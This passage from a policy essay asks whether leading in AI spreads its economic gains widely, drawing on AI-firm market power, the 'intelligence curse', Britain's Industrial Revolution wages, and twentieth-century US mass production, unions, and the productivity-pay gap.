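Falling prices can be a misleading sign of competition, though, because costs may be falling faster. Suppose the cost of a task drops from $10 to $1 while its price drops from $12 to $4. Customers pay a third of what they used to, yet the seller's margin has risen from 17 percent of the price to 75 percent. To judge market power, a regulator would need to know whether margins stay high after subtracting the cost of developing the models, and whether new firms can still enter the market.

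Even fierce competition between AI laboratories would not by itself spread the gains widely. Excess profits might go instead to the laboratories' suppliers, such as the only maker of an essential machine, or to their customers. If a town has one private hospital and AI cuts its costs, the hospital has little reason to charge patients less. Market power in ordinary industries can keep the gains from spreading whether a country leads in AI or imports it, and governments can address it without giving up a lead in AI models.

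### Political influence and the "intelligence curse"

Large profits also give firms' owners a strong reason to influence the rules. Suppose a country's AI firms earn $40 billion, and a proposed tax would take an extra $4 billion and divide it among 50 million households. Each household would gain $80, which is hardly enough to campaign for. The firms could spend $100 million fighting the tax and, if they won, still save $3.9 billion.

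AI firms can also use the AI race to make a patriotic argument. An opinion article on data centres, the Washington Examiner's *Stop foreign interests from stealing America’s AI future* (2026), accused some American politicians of "siding with global competitors over domestic interests". Lawmakers may find it hard to defend a tax or a safety rule against that charge. But voters can push back, as they have over data centres in several American states. One way to measure the influence of AI firms is to check whether a government drops popular taxes and rules as the firms' profits grow, while governments without large AI firms keep theirs.

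*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that the problem goes deeper than lobbying. Modern governments build schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI replaces most workers and governments live on taxes from AI companies, that incentive disappears. Politicians justify the AI race between countries by promising widely shared gains, but Drago and Laine fear that the race would discourage sharing, because a government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

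The argument is based on the "resource curse". Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, and one explanation is that their rulers don't need a productive population. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

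There are exceptions, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant death rate fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt use public services to win support. Norway, which saves its oil money in a public fund, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that oil made most countries less democratic but did not harm those that were already fairly democratic.

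Norway also undermines the test that Drago and Laine propose. They say the curse will be taking hold when government revenue looks less like that of the average rich country, where corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in 2022, and more like that of resource exporters. Their examples include Saudi Arabia, with 75 percent of revenue from oil, and Norway, with about 30 percent. By this measure, the curse should be taking hold in Norway, but Norway has avoided it. A better test is whether spending on schools and health falls as a government comes to rely on AI revenue.

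Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom vote but no longer work. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, but they worry that in autocracies, surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolt hopeless and so remove the pressure that helped people in Oman. Their argument is therefore most convincing for autocracies whose AI can replace nearly all workers, and much less convincing for established democracies where most people still have jobs.

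### The race as seen from other countries

Most countries cannot realistically lead in AI models. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that seeing AI as an arms race harms countries other than the United States and China. The largest AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and she thinks people wrongly assume that nations are too. A general-purpose technology can make many countries richer at once. Governments that see a race may think they have to choose a side, but they would do better to find out which foreign suppliers they depend on and where they have alternatives.

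Britain is one of Coyle's examples of the harm. Its government has chosen AI as a growth industry for British companies, but has signalled that it will enforce competition law less strictly against the dominant technology firms. Coyle considers this incoherent because new British companies need a chance to enter the market. She acknowledges that the government faces a dilemma, because the US government supports its technology giants.

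Coyle makes a good case for putting more effort into using AI than into matching the leaders' models. Her argument is less relevant to whether the United States itself gains from racing. Her proposals could also crowd out some wider benefit. She wants public bodies to consider whether a purchase supports domestic AI, and a hospital that chose a weaker British product for that reason would serve its patients less well in order to support British industry.

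## Britain, 1770 to 1870: the first industrial leader and its workers

Britain was the first country to industrialise. Advocates of national AI leadership point out how rich it became, while critics answer that its workers waited decades for a share of the gains and that some never got one.

### A lead in cotton, and later in steam

Indian cotton spinners had the best reputation in the world in the early 1700s, when spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795 British machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Cotton's share of British GDP rose from about 1 percent in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent thirty years later, and its share of exports rose from 6 percent to 42 percent. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, England was "the workshop of the world"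 by 1860.

Britain led in inventing and using machines, but for a long time it used them in only a few industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed about 13 percent of workers, as Nicholas Crafts (2020) notes in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that they spread slowly. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870.

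National income therefore pulled ahead slowly. Output per worker rose only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. Foreign customers also shared in the gain, because competition among mills drove down the price of cloth. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought about 44 percent fewer imports than in 1801, but Britain still gained overall because the mills' costs had fallen too. Britain banned exports of textile machinery until 1843, but the technology still spread through western Europe and North America, and incomes there rose as well.

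### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) named this period of slow wage growth after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12 percent and did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

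Allen traces the pause to a shortage of capital. Suppose a workshop has ten benches for ten workers, and a new technique lets each worker produce twice as much if he has two benches. The technique is worth little until somebody supplies ten more benches. Until then, bench owners can charge more for their benches while the workers can't get higher wages.

In Allen's model, capital was scarce across the whole economy, and firms could not easily substitute labour for it. He estimates that in 1810 a 10 percent change in the relative cost of labour and capital would have changed the ratio in which firms used them by only about 2 percent. Each new mill worker needed a machine, a house and a street. As the new technology raised demand for capital, its annual return rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits grew from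 about a fifth of national income to over two-fifths.

Those profits eventually ended the shortage. Household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from property owners. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents. As profits grew, owners raised investment from about 6 percent of GDP in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to go with the new technology, and after that higher productivity raised wages.

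Allen fitted the model to the growth of output and to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. He gave it no information about when wages stalled or recovered, but it still gets the timing about right. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, provided the wage and profit figures it reproduces are accurate.

### Measuring wages two centuries later

To estimate real wages, historians collect records of money wages, average them across occupations, and divide by an index of what a working family's shopping cost. The main series show nearly the same money wages but different prices after 1815, which greatly changes the estimate of real wages. For example, a 50 percent rise in money wages is a 12 percent rise in real wages if prices rose 34 percent, but a 47 percent rise if prices rose only 2 percent.

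Bread was the biggest item. Charles Feinstein, whose 1998 series is the source of the 12 percent figure, put bread and flour at about 30 percent of the family budget. Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, put them at 18.5 percent, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. He also inferred bread prices from wheat prices, because he suspected that the quality of bread had fallen.

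In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen instead used recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. He accepted Clark's rent figures, which come from what tenants of charities paid, and still reached a result close to Feinstein's. Clark later gave bread a much larger weight but kept his method of pricing it. Allen's case seems stronger, since a recorded price is better evidence than an inferred one.

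Many wage records give pay by the day, but nobody knows how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and found that incomes during the Industrial Revolution were higher than day wages had implied. Part of the difference came from people working more days rather than from higher daily pay.

According to the newest figures, output per worker rose about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the pause in wage growth looks very different depending on which wage series is used.

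| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | How it differs | Was there a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | Bread has a large weight | Yes, wages rose a third as much as output |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% | Feinstein's money wages, revised prices | Yes, wages rose half as much as output |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Workers hired by the year | Barely, over the whole period |
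| Clark, as updated in 2010 | 46.5% | Prices fall faster after 1815 | Only until the 1810s, after which wages outran output |

Crafts kept Allen's wage data but replaced his output figures. He found that even by Allen's own method, output per worker should have grown 39 percent, not 46. By Crafts's estimates, output per worker rose 44 percent from 1770 to 1840 while real wages rose 27 percent, and by 1850 wage growth since 1770 had nearly caught up.

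Crafts also examined whether employers had kept the difference, and concluded that they mostly had not. Employers paid wages out of what their goods sold for, and the prices of cloth and other exports fell faster than the prices of what workers bought, such as bread and housing. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages had risen 40 percent by 1840, nearly as much as output per worker. Labour's share of national income was 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840. Profits took a larger share, but the increase came from landlords, whose share fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

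If Crafts is right, workers gained little mainly because the economy grew slowly, and a fairer government would have had less to redistribute than Engels supposed. Workers' living standards still rose by only about a quarter in seventy years. Crafts's figures also fit poorly with Allen's mechanism. They show the profit share rising from 17 to 27 percent by 1810, before most of the economy used the new machines, and then staying roughly flat for decades.

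### The handloom weavers

National averages are a poor guide to how workers fared when machines took over their work. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first made weavers prosperous, because no good machine yet existed to weave it into cloth. Between about 1780 and 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week at home. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

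Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' average weekly pay then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while factory workers in the same industry earned about 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

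The timing of the fall in handloom weavers' pay only partly fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the power loom caused it. By 1820, when pay had already more than halved, factories employed just 11,000 weavers, fewer than one for every twenty handloom weavers. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Newcomers crowding into an easy trade probably caused much of the early fall. After 1820 the power loom was decisive, because by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could do up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

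Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Their number began to fall only after 1831, and by then many seem to have been working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Some stayed because they could not bear factory discipline, but the mills also had few places for them before the 1820s, and owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. A man who took up weaving at 20 in 1800 was 50 when his pay had fallen to less than a third of its 1806 level, so the later rise in British wages did him little good.

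The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book to explain that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, since Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, though nobody has found the moment when it happened. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter more mildly. He thinks Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving, and saving to eventually increase the demand for labour, which is close to Allen's model.

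### Why pay rose after about 1840

Historians largely agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. Several developments often credited with the rise came too late to have started it. Parliament didn't repeal the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive, until 1846, and cheap American grain arrived in large quantities only after 1870. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had little legal protection until the 1870s.

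All of these probably helped later. Cheap grain made wages go further, and unions and voters could press for a larger share of what industry earned. The Factory Acts, which limited children's working hours from the 1830s, also improved lives in ways a wage index doesn't measure. Slower population growth is a weaker explanation because, as Allen points out, the population grew as fast after 1860 as in the first half of the century.

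Allen credits the capital that owners had built up by then. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks for workers, which Acemoglu also wants AI to create. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Britain also imported American methods of standardising parts, which created technical jobs for people without craft training. Acemoglu and Johnson date most of these changes to after 1850. However, the lower middle class had already grown from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, so new kinds of work were also appearing during the pause.

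A simpler explanation is that there was finally more to share. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew 0.31 percent a year in 1800–1830 and 0.92 percent in 1830–1860, while annual growth in real wages rose from 0.15 percent to 1.01 percent. Steam was spreading to railways, ships and ordinary factories in these decades. This fits Ding's argument that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when its use spreads through their economies. In Britain that took most of a century after Watt's patent.

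### What workers would have earned otherwise

Slow wage growth may have been much better than the alternative, which was falling wages. Wars and bad harvests pushed up food prices around 1800. People were also marrying younger, and fewer were dying of smallpox and typhus, so population growth reached 1.5 percent a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that the English economy could absorb population growth of only 0.4 percent a year without wages falling before 1760, but 1.5 percent after that.

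In Crafts and Mills's model, real wages would have grown 1.15 percent a year between 1780 and 1840 without the population surge, nearly doubling, instead of the actual 0.15 percent a year. With the surge but without the Industrial Revolution, wages would have fallen by 88 percent. Crafts and Mills call that result unrealistic, since births and deaths would have adjusted long before. Crafts's simpler calculation suggests that the extra population would have cut wages by about 25 percent by 1820. Population growth also held wages back in Allen's model. When he removes it, wages nearly keep up with output and the pause disappears.

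Some of the population surge may have come from industry, if factory and weaving jobs let couples marry sooner. Crafts and Mills also leave out any effect of population on invention. Even so, British workers as a group would probably not have been better off in 1840 without the new machines. Wages grew significantly in the industrial North of England but stagnated in the South, which supports this view. The gains in the North came with poor living conditions, though, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

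These comparisons are with a Britain that had no industry. Britain might have done about as well by following another country into industry, but there is less evidence on that question. Allen reports that workers in Britain and the Low Countries already earned more in the eighteenth century than workers anywhere else in Europe or Asia, so higher pay in Britain than in Germany in 1850 would not show that industrial leadership had raised British wages. Allen has also argued that high wages helped cause Britain's lead by giving inventors a reason to save labour, although Humphries and Schneider find no such incentive in spinners' wages.

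The United States adopted steam power and mechanised cotton production after Britain, and its free workers did well enough to attract British ones. Millions of Britons left for North America and Australasia in the nineteenth century. This emigration suggests that ordinary workers could prosper in a country that had learned its first industrial techniques from abroad. It doesn't prove that workers do better in a follower country than in the leader, because cheap land was a large part of the attraction.

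The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and became the main supply for Lancashire's mills. Slaveholders forced enslaved people to move across the Deep South to grow it. These workers were as necessary to Britain's lead as the spinners were, but no British wage series includes them.

### Whether sharing the gains weakened the lead

The gains spread at first mainly through rising demand for labour, and later through politics as well. Allen's model implies that spreading them sooner would have slowed industrial growth, because "income had to shift in favour of property owners" to pay for investment.

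His own figures on saving make this doubtful. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so if the government had taken £100 of profit in tax, private investment might have fallen by £20. The government could have spent £30 of the revenue on houses and sewers, more than replacing that investment, and still had £70 for workers. High taxes might also have discouraged some owners from building mills, which would have made the gain smaller. In any case, fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and a Parliament dominated by landowners would not have tried such a policy.

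Innovation hardly slowed once wages caught up. Economists measure it roughly by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers, capital and land do not explain. In Allen's data this was 0.94 percent a year between 1830 and 1860 and 0.89 percent a year between 1860 and 1900, when real wages rose 1.61 percent a year. Britain later lost its industrial lead to the United States, but probably not because of high pay, since British workers were emigrating there to earn more.

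## The United States, 1900 to 1973: mass production and rising pay

The United States is the best historical case for the claim that a country can lead in a technology and share the gains widely. It led in electrified mass production from about 1910 and became much richer than its main industrial rivals. Between the 1940s and 1973, ordinary workers' pay rose almost as fast as output. But most of the sharing began about thirty years after the lead did, during a world war, which complicates the case.

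### The electrified factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so managers had to put machines where the belts could reach. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Henry Ford's engineers did this in Michigan and added a moving assembly line in 1913, which cut the time to assemble a car's chassis from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half. The price of a Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 in the mid-1920s.

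By 1930 electricity supplied 80 percent of the power in American manufacturing, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), and American factories made more than four-fifths of the world's cars. Europeans had done much of the early work on both electric motors and cars, so the American lead was mostly in production and use.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person was 8 percent above Britain's in 1913, 25 percent above it in 1929 and 38 percent above it in 1950. Mass production doesn't explain all of this growing lead, since the two world wars hurt Britain far more, and the United States also had cheap oil and a huge home market.

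### What electricity did to jobs

Electrification alone did not make pay more equal. *Taking technology to task* (Gray, 2013) used data on the tasks in each occupation and found that electrification "hollowed out" the range of skills in manufacturing. Employers wanted more clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones, and workers in the middle of that range lost out to those at both ends.

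Rich places may have electrified first, which makes it hard to tell what electricity did to jobs there. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) gets around this by using each area's potential for hydroelectric power, which depends on rivers and slopes. Between 1910 and 1940, electrification raised the share of operatives, the workers who run machines, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county and cut the share of farmers by 2.9 points. Running a machine was probably a better job for many farmhands and a worse one for craftsmen whose trades factories had split into simple tasks.

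In North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. *Gains from factory electrification* reports that average wages rose too, but the reward for skill increased and the labour share fell, so owners gained more than workers.

In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, Goldin and Katz found that industries using more purchased electricity between 1909 and 1929 paid production workers substantially more. These industries also employed better-educated blue-collar workers, so some of the extra pay probably reflected their schooling. If so, a worker with little education would have gained less from electrification than the industry averages suggest.

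### The 1920s and the decades after the war

The 1920s resemble the critics' account of a technology boom. Output per worker in manufacturing rose about 43 percent between 1919 and 1929, as John Kenneth Galbraith noted in his history of the 1929 crash, while wages rose much less. According to tax records, the richest tenth's share of income grew from about 38 percent in 1920 to 46 percent in 1928. Henry Ford had more than doubled his basic wage to $5 a day in 1914, largely because workers kept quitting, but most employers did not raise pay as much.

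Pay differences among workers had nevertheless begun to shrink. *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century* (Goldin and Katz, 1999) reports that wage gaps narrowed several times before 1950, and that education raised pay less in 1939 than in 1914. So in the 1920s clerks were losing some of their pay advantage over labourers, while the richest Americans pulled further ahead of both.

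After the war, typical pay kept up with output per hour until 1973, then fell behind. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the labour movement, calculates that output per hour rose about 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, while the hourly pay and benefits of production and non-supervisory workers rose about 91 percent. The top tenth's share of income had dropped from 44 percent in 1940 to 32 percent in 1945, and it stayed near a third until the 1970s.

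### The compression of the 1940s

Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo named the wartime narrowing of pay in *The Great Compression* (1992). In 1940, a man at the 90th percentile of earnings made about 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th percentile. By 1950, he made about 2.9 times as much. Pay gaps narrowed between occupations, education levels, and age groups, and also among men who were alike in all these respects.

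An earlier draft by Goldin and Margo (1991) found that wages were no more unequal in 1939 than in the late 1920s, so the narrowing of the 1940s did not just reverse a widening during the Depression. Inflation does not explain the narrowing either. Frydman and Molloy (2024), in *A Real Great Compression*, used the budgets of about 2,000 urban families to calculate separate inflation rates for different groups. Rich and poor spent their money similarly enough that real wages narrowed about as much as money wages.

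Goldin and Margo gave some of the credit to the war and to the National War Labor Board, which controlled wages. They gave much of it to rising demand for unskilled workers while the number of educated workers was growing fast.

The Board set a "bracket" for each key occupation in each region. Suppose the bracket for stenographers was $1 an hour. An employer could raise a stenographer's pay from 80 cents to $1 without special permission, but a colleague who earned $1.20 could not get a raise. After the full raise, the colleague earned 20 percent more than the first stenographer, down from 50 percent more.

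Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, calculated that the ratio between high and low earners would have fallen by about 29 percent between 1939 and 1945 if every worker below a bracket had risen to it and nobody above it had received a raise. That is nearly as much as the fall Goldin and Margo found for the whole decade. But it is an upper limit, since the rules didn't require employers to give raises. Pay also narrowed least over the decade in the occupations where the brackets should have compressed it most. And the brackets explain little of the fall in the reward for education, because the Board set them separately for each occupation, so they did little to narrow the gap between, for example, engineers and typists.

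Wage controls may have started the compression, but they ended in 1945 and cannot explain why pay stayed compressed for another generation.

### Schools

Goldin and Katz explain much of the longer trend as a race between technology and education. New technology steadily raises the demand for educated workers, which widens pay gaps, while schools raise the supply, which narrows them. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007), they tested this idea on the college wage premium, which is how much more college graduates earn than people who stopped at high school. They used an unusually detailed Iowa census of 1915, federal censuses from 1940 to 1960, and annual surveys from 1963 to 2005.

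They assumed that demand for graduates grew at a fairly steady rate and asked how well changes in supply could explain the premium. A 10 percent increase in the supply of college workers relative to others cut the premium by about 6 percent. Between 1915 and 1960, supply outgrew demand by about 1 percent a year, enough to lower the premium by roughly 0.6 percent a year.

High schools mattered more at first, because few people went to college. From 1915 to 1940, the number of high school graduates in the workforce grew 5.5 percent a year relative to the number of workers without a diploma. Americans born in 1876 had 7.3 years of schooling on average by age 30, and those born in 1951 had 13.2, according to *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020).

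The supply-and-demand model fails in the 1940s. Graduates' relative pay in 1949 was about 13 percent lower than it predicts, which Goldin and Katz attribute to unions, leftover wartime wage policies and a temporary boom in demand for factory workers. Relative pay partly recovered in the 1950s. Goldin and Katz also inferred the steady growth in demand from wages rather than measuring it directly. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred growth may partly reflect strong unions and more egalitarian ideas about pay before 1979.

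The spread of high schools may explain some of the link between national leadership and shared gains. Electrified industries hired better-educated workers, so schools probably helped the United States to lead, and they also narrowed pay gaps. A country that built the schools and imported the machines could have had much of the same benefit.

### Unions

For decades economists could see that inequality was low when union membership was high, but no regular survey from before 1973 showed who the members were. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found this information in old opinion polls. Gallup had often asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Combined with other surveys, its polls gave them about 980,000 observations from 1936 to 1986.

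Between 11 and 15 percent of households had a union member in the late 1930s, and the share roughly doubled during World War II. Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than those of similar non-union households. Less educated families gained the most, and from the mid-1940s non-white families gained more than white ones, although many union branches were still segregated.

Farber and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much of the fall in household income inequality between 1936 and 1968 came from unions. They first calculated what inequality would have been if every union household had earned what a similar non-union household did, and found that unions explained 23 percent of the fall. That estimate leaves out any effect on other workers, such as raises from employers who wanted to keep a union out. Comparing years for the country as a whole gave 35 percent. Comparing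 states, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, gave 14 to 17 percent.

These comparisons don't rule out that something else both strengthened unions and reduced inequality, so Farber and colleagues looked at two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. Union membership rose more and inequality fell further in states where these policies had more effect. Using both policies together, they found that an increase of 10 percentage points in union membership cut the top tenth's share of a state's income by about 6 points and raised the labour share by about 3.

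Defence factories might have equalised pay even without unions, by hiring many low-skilled workers. The Korean War helps test this explanation, because largely the same states received contracts but this time the government attached no pro-union conditions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed in step with the spending.

The new unions organized workers at the leading firms of the day, including General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel. If those firms earned rent, their workers could now bargain for part of it. This is predistribution, meaning rules that change who earns what before taxes and transfers. The workers' bargaining power depended on the leading firms employing hundreds of thousands of people who could stop production by walking out.

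### Whether state-led races paid the workers near them

During the Second World War, the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, NBER, 2020) compares fields and counties that received much of this money with those that received little, and American patents with British and French ones. By 1970, American patenting in the fields the Office had supported was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France.

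Jobs followed the wartime programme's patents, but slowly. In communications and electronics manufacturing, places with twice as many of these patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65 percent more employment in the 1970s. Most of the growth came in counties that already patented heavily in these fields before the war, and the gap in inventive output between regions widened. To benefit directly, workers had to live in or move to a county where these industries grew.

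The space race was more disappointing. Congress created NASA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and by 1966 the agency was spending 4.4 percent of the federal budget. NASA chose capable firms that might have grown anyway. To allow for this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, searched American patents from before 1958 for space technologies identified in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme. This showed them which industries in each county were ready for space work before NASA existed. They then compared the growth of these industries with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

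The industries that received the money grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others, Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending, according to Florida State University (2026). A draft by Kantor and Whalley (2023) had estimated $1.60, so the exact figure is unreliable. Both versions found that firms became larger without becoming noticeably more productive.

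Kantor thinks this is because NASA mostly combined and sped up existing ideas instead of producing new knowledge. The study also leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own laboratories, where more of the basic research took place. Both studies offer more evidence on where people worked than on what they earned, but they give little reason to expect a technology race to raise pay far from the contractors.

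### Followers whose incomes grew faster

Incomes in Western Europe and Japan were lower than in the United States in 1950, but then grew faster. Maddison's estimates, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power, show how much faster.

| Country | Output per person, 1950 | Output per person, 1973 | Times larger | Share of US level, 1950 | Share of US level, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $9,600 | $16,700 | 1.7 | 100% | 100% |
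| Britain | $6,900 | $12,000 | 1.7 | 73% | 72% |
| France | $5,300 | $13,100 | 2.5 | 55% | 79% |
| Germany, East and West | $3,900 | $12,000 | 3.1 | 41% | 72% |
| Japan | $1,900 | $11,400 | 6.0 | 20% | 69% |

Pay can grow at a different rate from output per person, but such large differences in output growth between countries must have affected workers' pay. For Japanese pay to have grown no faster than American pay, workers' share of Japan's income would have had to fall by about 70 percent, and there was no fall close to that size.

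American workers still had higher incomes in 1973. The followers grew quickly because they could copy methods American firms had already worked out, rebuild what the war had destroyed, and move people from farms into factories. The poorest country in the table grew fastest, as one would expect if catching up was the main reason. Americans' higher incomes may not have come from leading, since the United States also had more land and oil, and its cities had not been bombed.

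But catching up was not automatic. Britain could copy American methods as easily as France could, yet it gained no ground on the United States. France started about a quarter poorer than Britain and finished richer. Something besides how far a country trailed the leader must have mattered, perhaps policy and perhaps the larger number of French farmers who could still move to better-paid work. The important point for shared gains is that French and German workers prospered by using mass production well, decades after Americans had taken the lead in it.

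### Whether high taxes and strong unions weakened the lead

The top federal income tax rate was 91 percent or more for most of the years from 1951 to 1963, and large companies paid 52 percent on most of their profits for much of that time. Few people paid the top rate, because it applied only to very high incomes and there were many ways to avoid it. Even so, the rich bore a much heavier tax burden than before 1940 or after 1981.

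Output per person grew about 2.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, up from 1.6 percent between 1913 and 1950, and American firms still led in computers and aircraft at the end of the period. Growth might have been faster with lower taxes, and economists tracking individual inventors find that higher taxes reduce patenting. But taxes are a poor explanation for the narrowing gap with Europe, where governments also taxed heavily and unions were strong.

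Farber and colleagues found no sign that growth was slower in states where unions reduced inequality. Income per person tended to be slightly higher where membership rose, and their estimates rule out even a small negative effect. Comparing states could still miss damage to an industry's position in the world. The economists Simeon Alder, David Lagakos and Lee Ohanian blame much of the decline of the industrial Midwest since 1950 on weak competition and the threat of strikes, which gave steel and car companies less reason to invest. They argue that unions did harm mainly because the companies faced so few rivals, and that the problem eased once imports arrived and strikes became rarer in the 1980s.

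## The United States, 1973 to 2020: the digital lead and typical pay

The United States led in digital technology at least as clearly as it had led in mass production. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and American firms later dominated personal computer software, internet search and online retail. By the end of 2020, four of the world's five most valuable listed companies were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

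This lead took more than twenty years to show up in national income. According to Draghi's report on European competitiveness, productivity in the European Union rose to 95 percent of the American level by 1995, then fell below 80 percent. The report calculates that, excluding the technology sector, Europe's productivity growth over the last two decades would have roughly matched America's. So the lead eventually raised American output, but typical pay didn't rise with it. Pay had almost kept up with output per hour until 1973, then fell far behind.

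### The gap between productivity and typical pay

The best-known figures on the gap between productivity and pay come from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI)'s *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026). They show that output per hour rose 74 percent between 1973 and 2019, while hourly pay and benefits rose 25 percent for production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about four-fifths of the private workforce. All of that 25 percent increase came after 1995, when these workers still earned about 2 percent less an hour than in 1973. Pay therefore did worst before most internet companies existed, and any argument that those companies caused weak pay has to account for this.

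Economists disagree about the size of the gap because it depends on what they compare. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of EPI give annual growth rates for several measures in the *International Productivity Monitor* (2021). Converting these rates into totals for 1979 to 2019 shows where the gap comes from.

| Measure | Growth, 1979–2019 | Reason for the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
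| Output per hour | 86% | |
| Output per hour, minus depreciation | 72% | Some output only replaces worn-out equipment |
| The same, in consumer prices | 60% | Prices of what workers buy rose faster than prices of what they produce |
| Average pay and benefits | 48% | The labour share fell |
| Median pay and benefits | 16% | High earners' pay grew faster |
| Median wage without benefits | 15% | Benefits grew slightly faster than wages |

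Depending on which rows they compare, a critic can report a gap of 71 percentage points (first and last) and a defender a gap of 12 (third and fourth). The largest step, 32 points, is between average and median pay. So over these forty years the typical worker lost more ground to highly paid employees than to shareholders, although the two mattered about equally after 2000.

The small effect of benefits partly reflects an assumption. Economists have no long record of the median worker's benefits, so they assume those benefits grew in line with the average. If high earners' health insurance and pensions improved more, the median worker did worse than the table shows.

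The choice of price index matters more. The consumer price index usually shows higher inflation than the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which adjusts faster when shoppers switch to cheaper goods. In figures from Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers for 1976 to 2019, median pay and benefits grew about 19 percent when adjusted with the consumer price index and 35 percent with the PCE index, while productivity grew about 74 percent. With the PCE index, average pay kept up with productivity, but median pay still grew only about half as much as productivity.

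### Taxes and transfers

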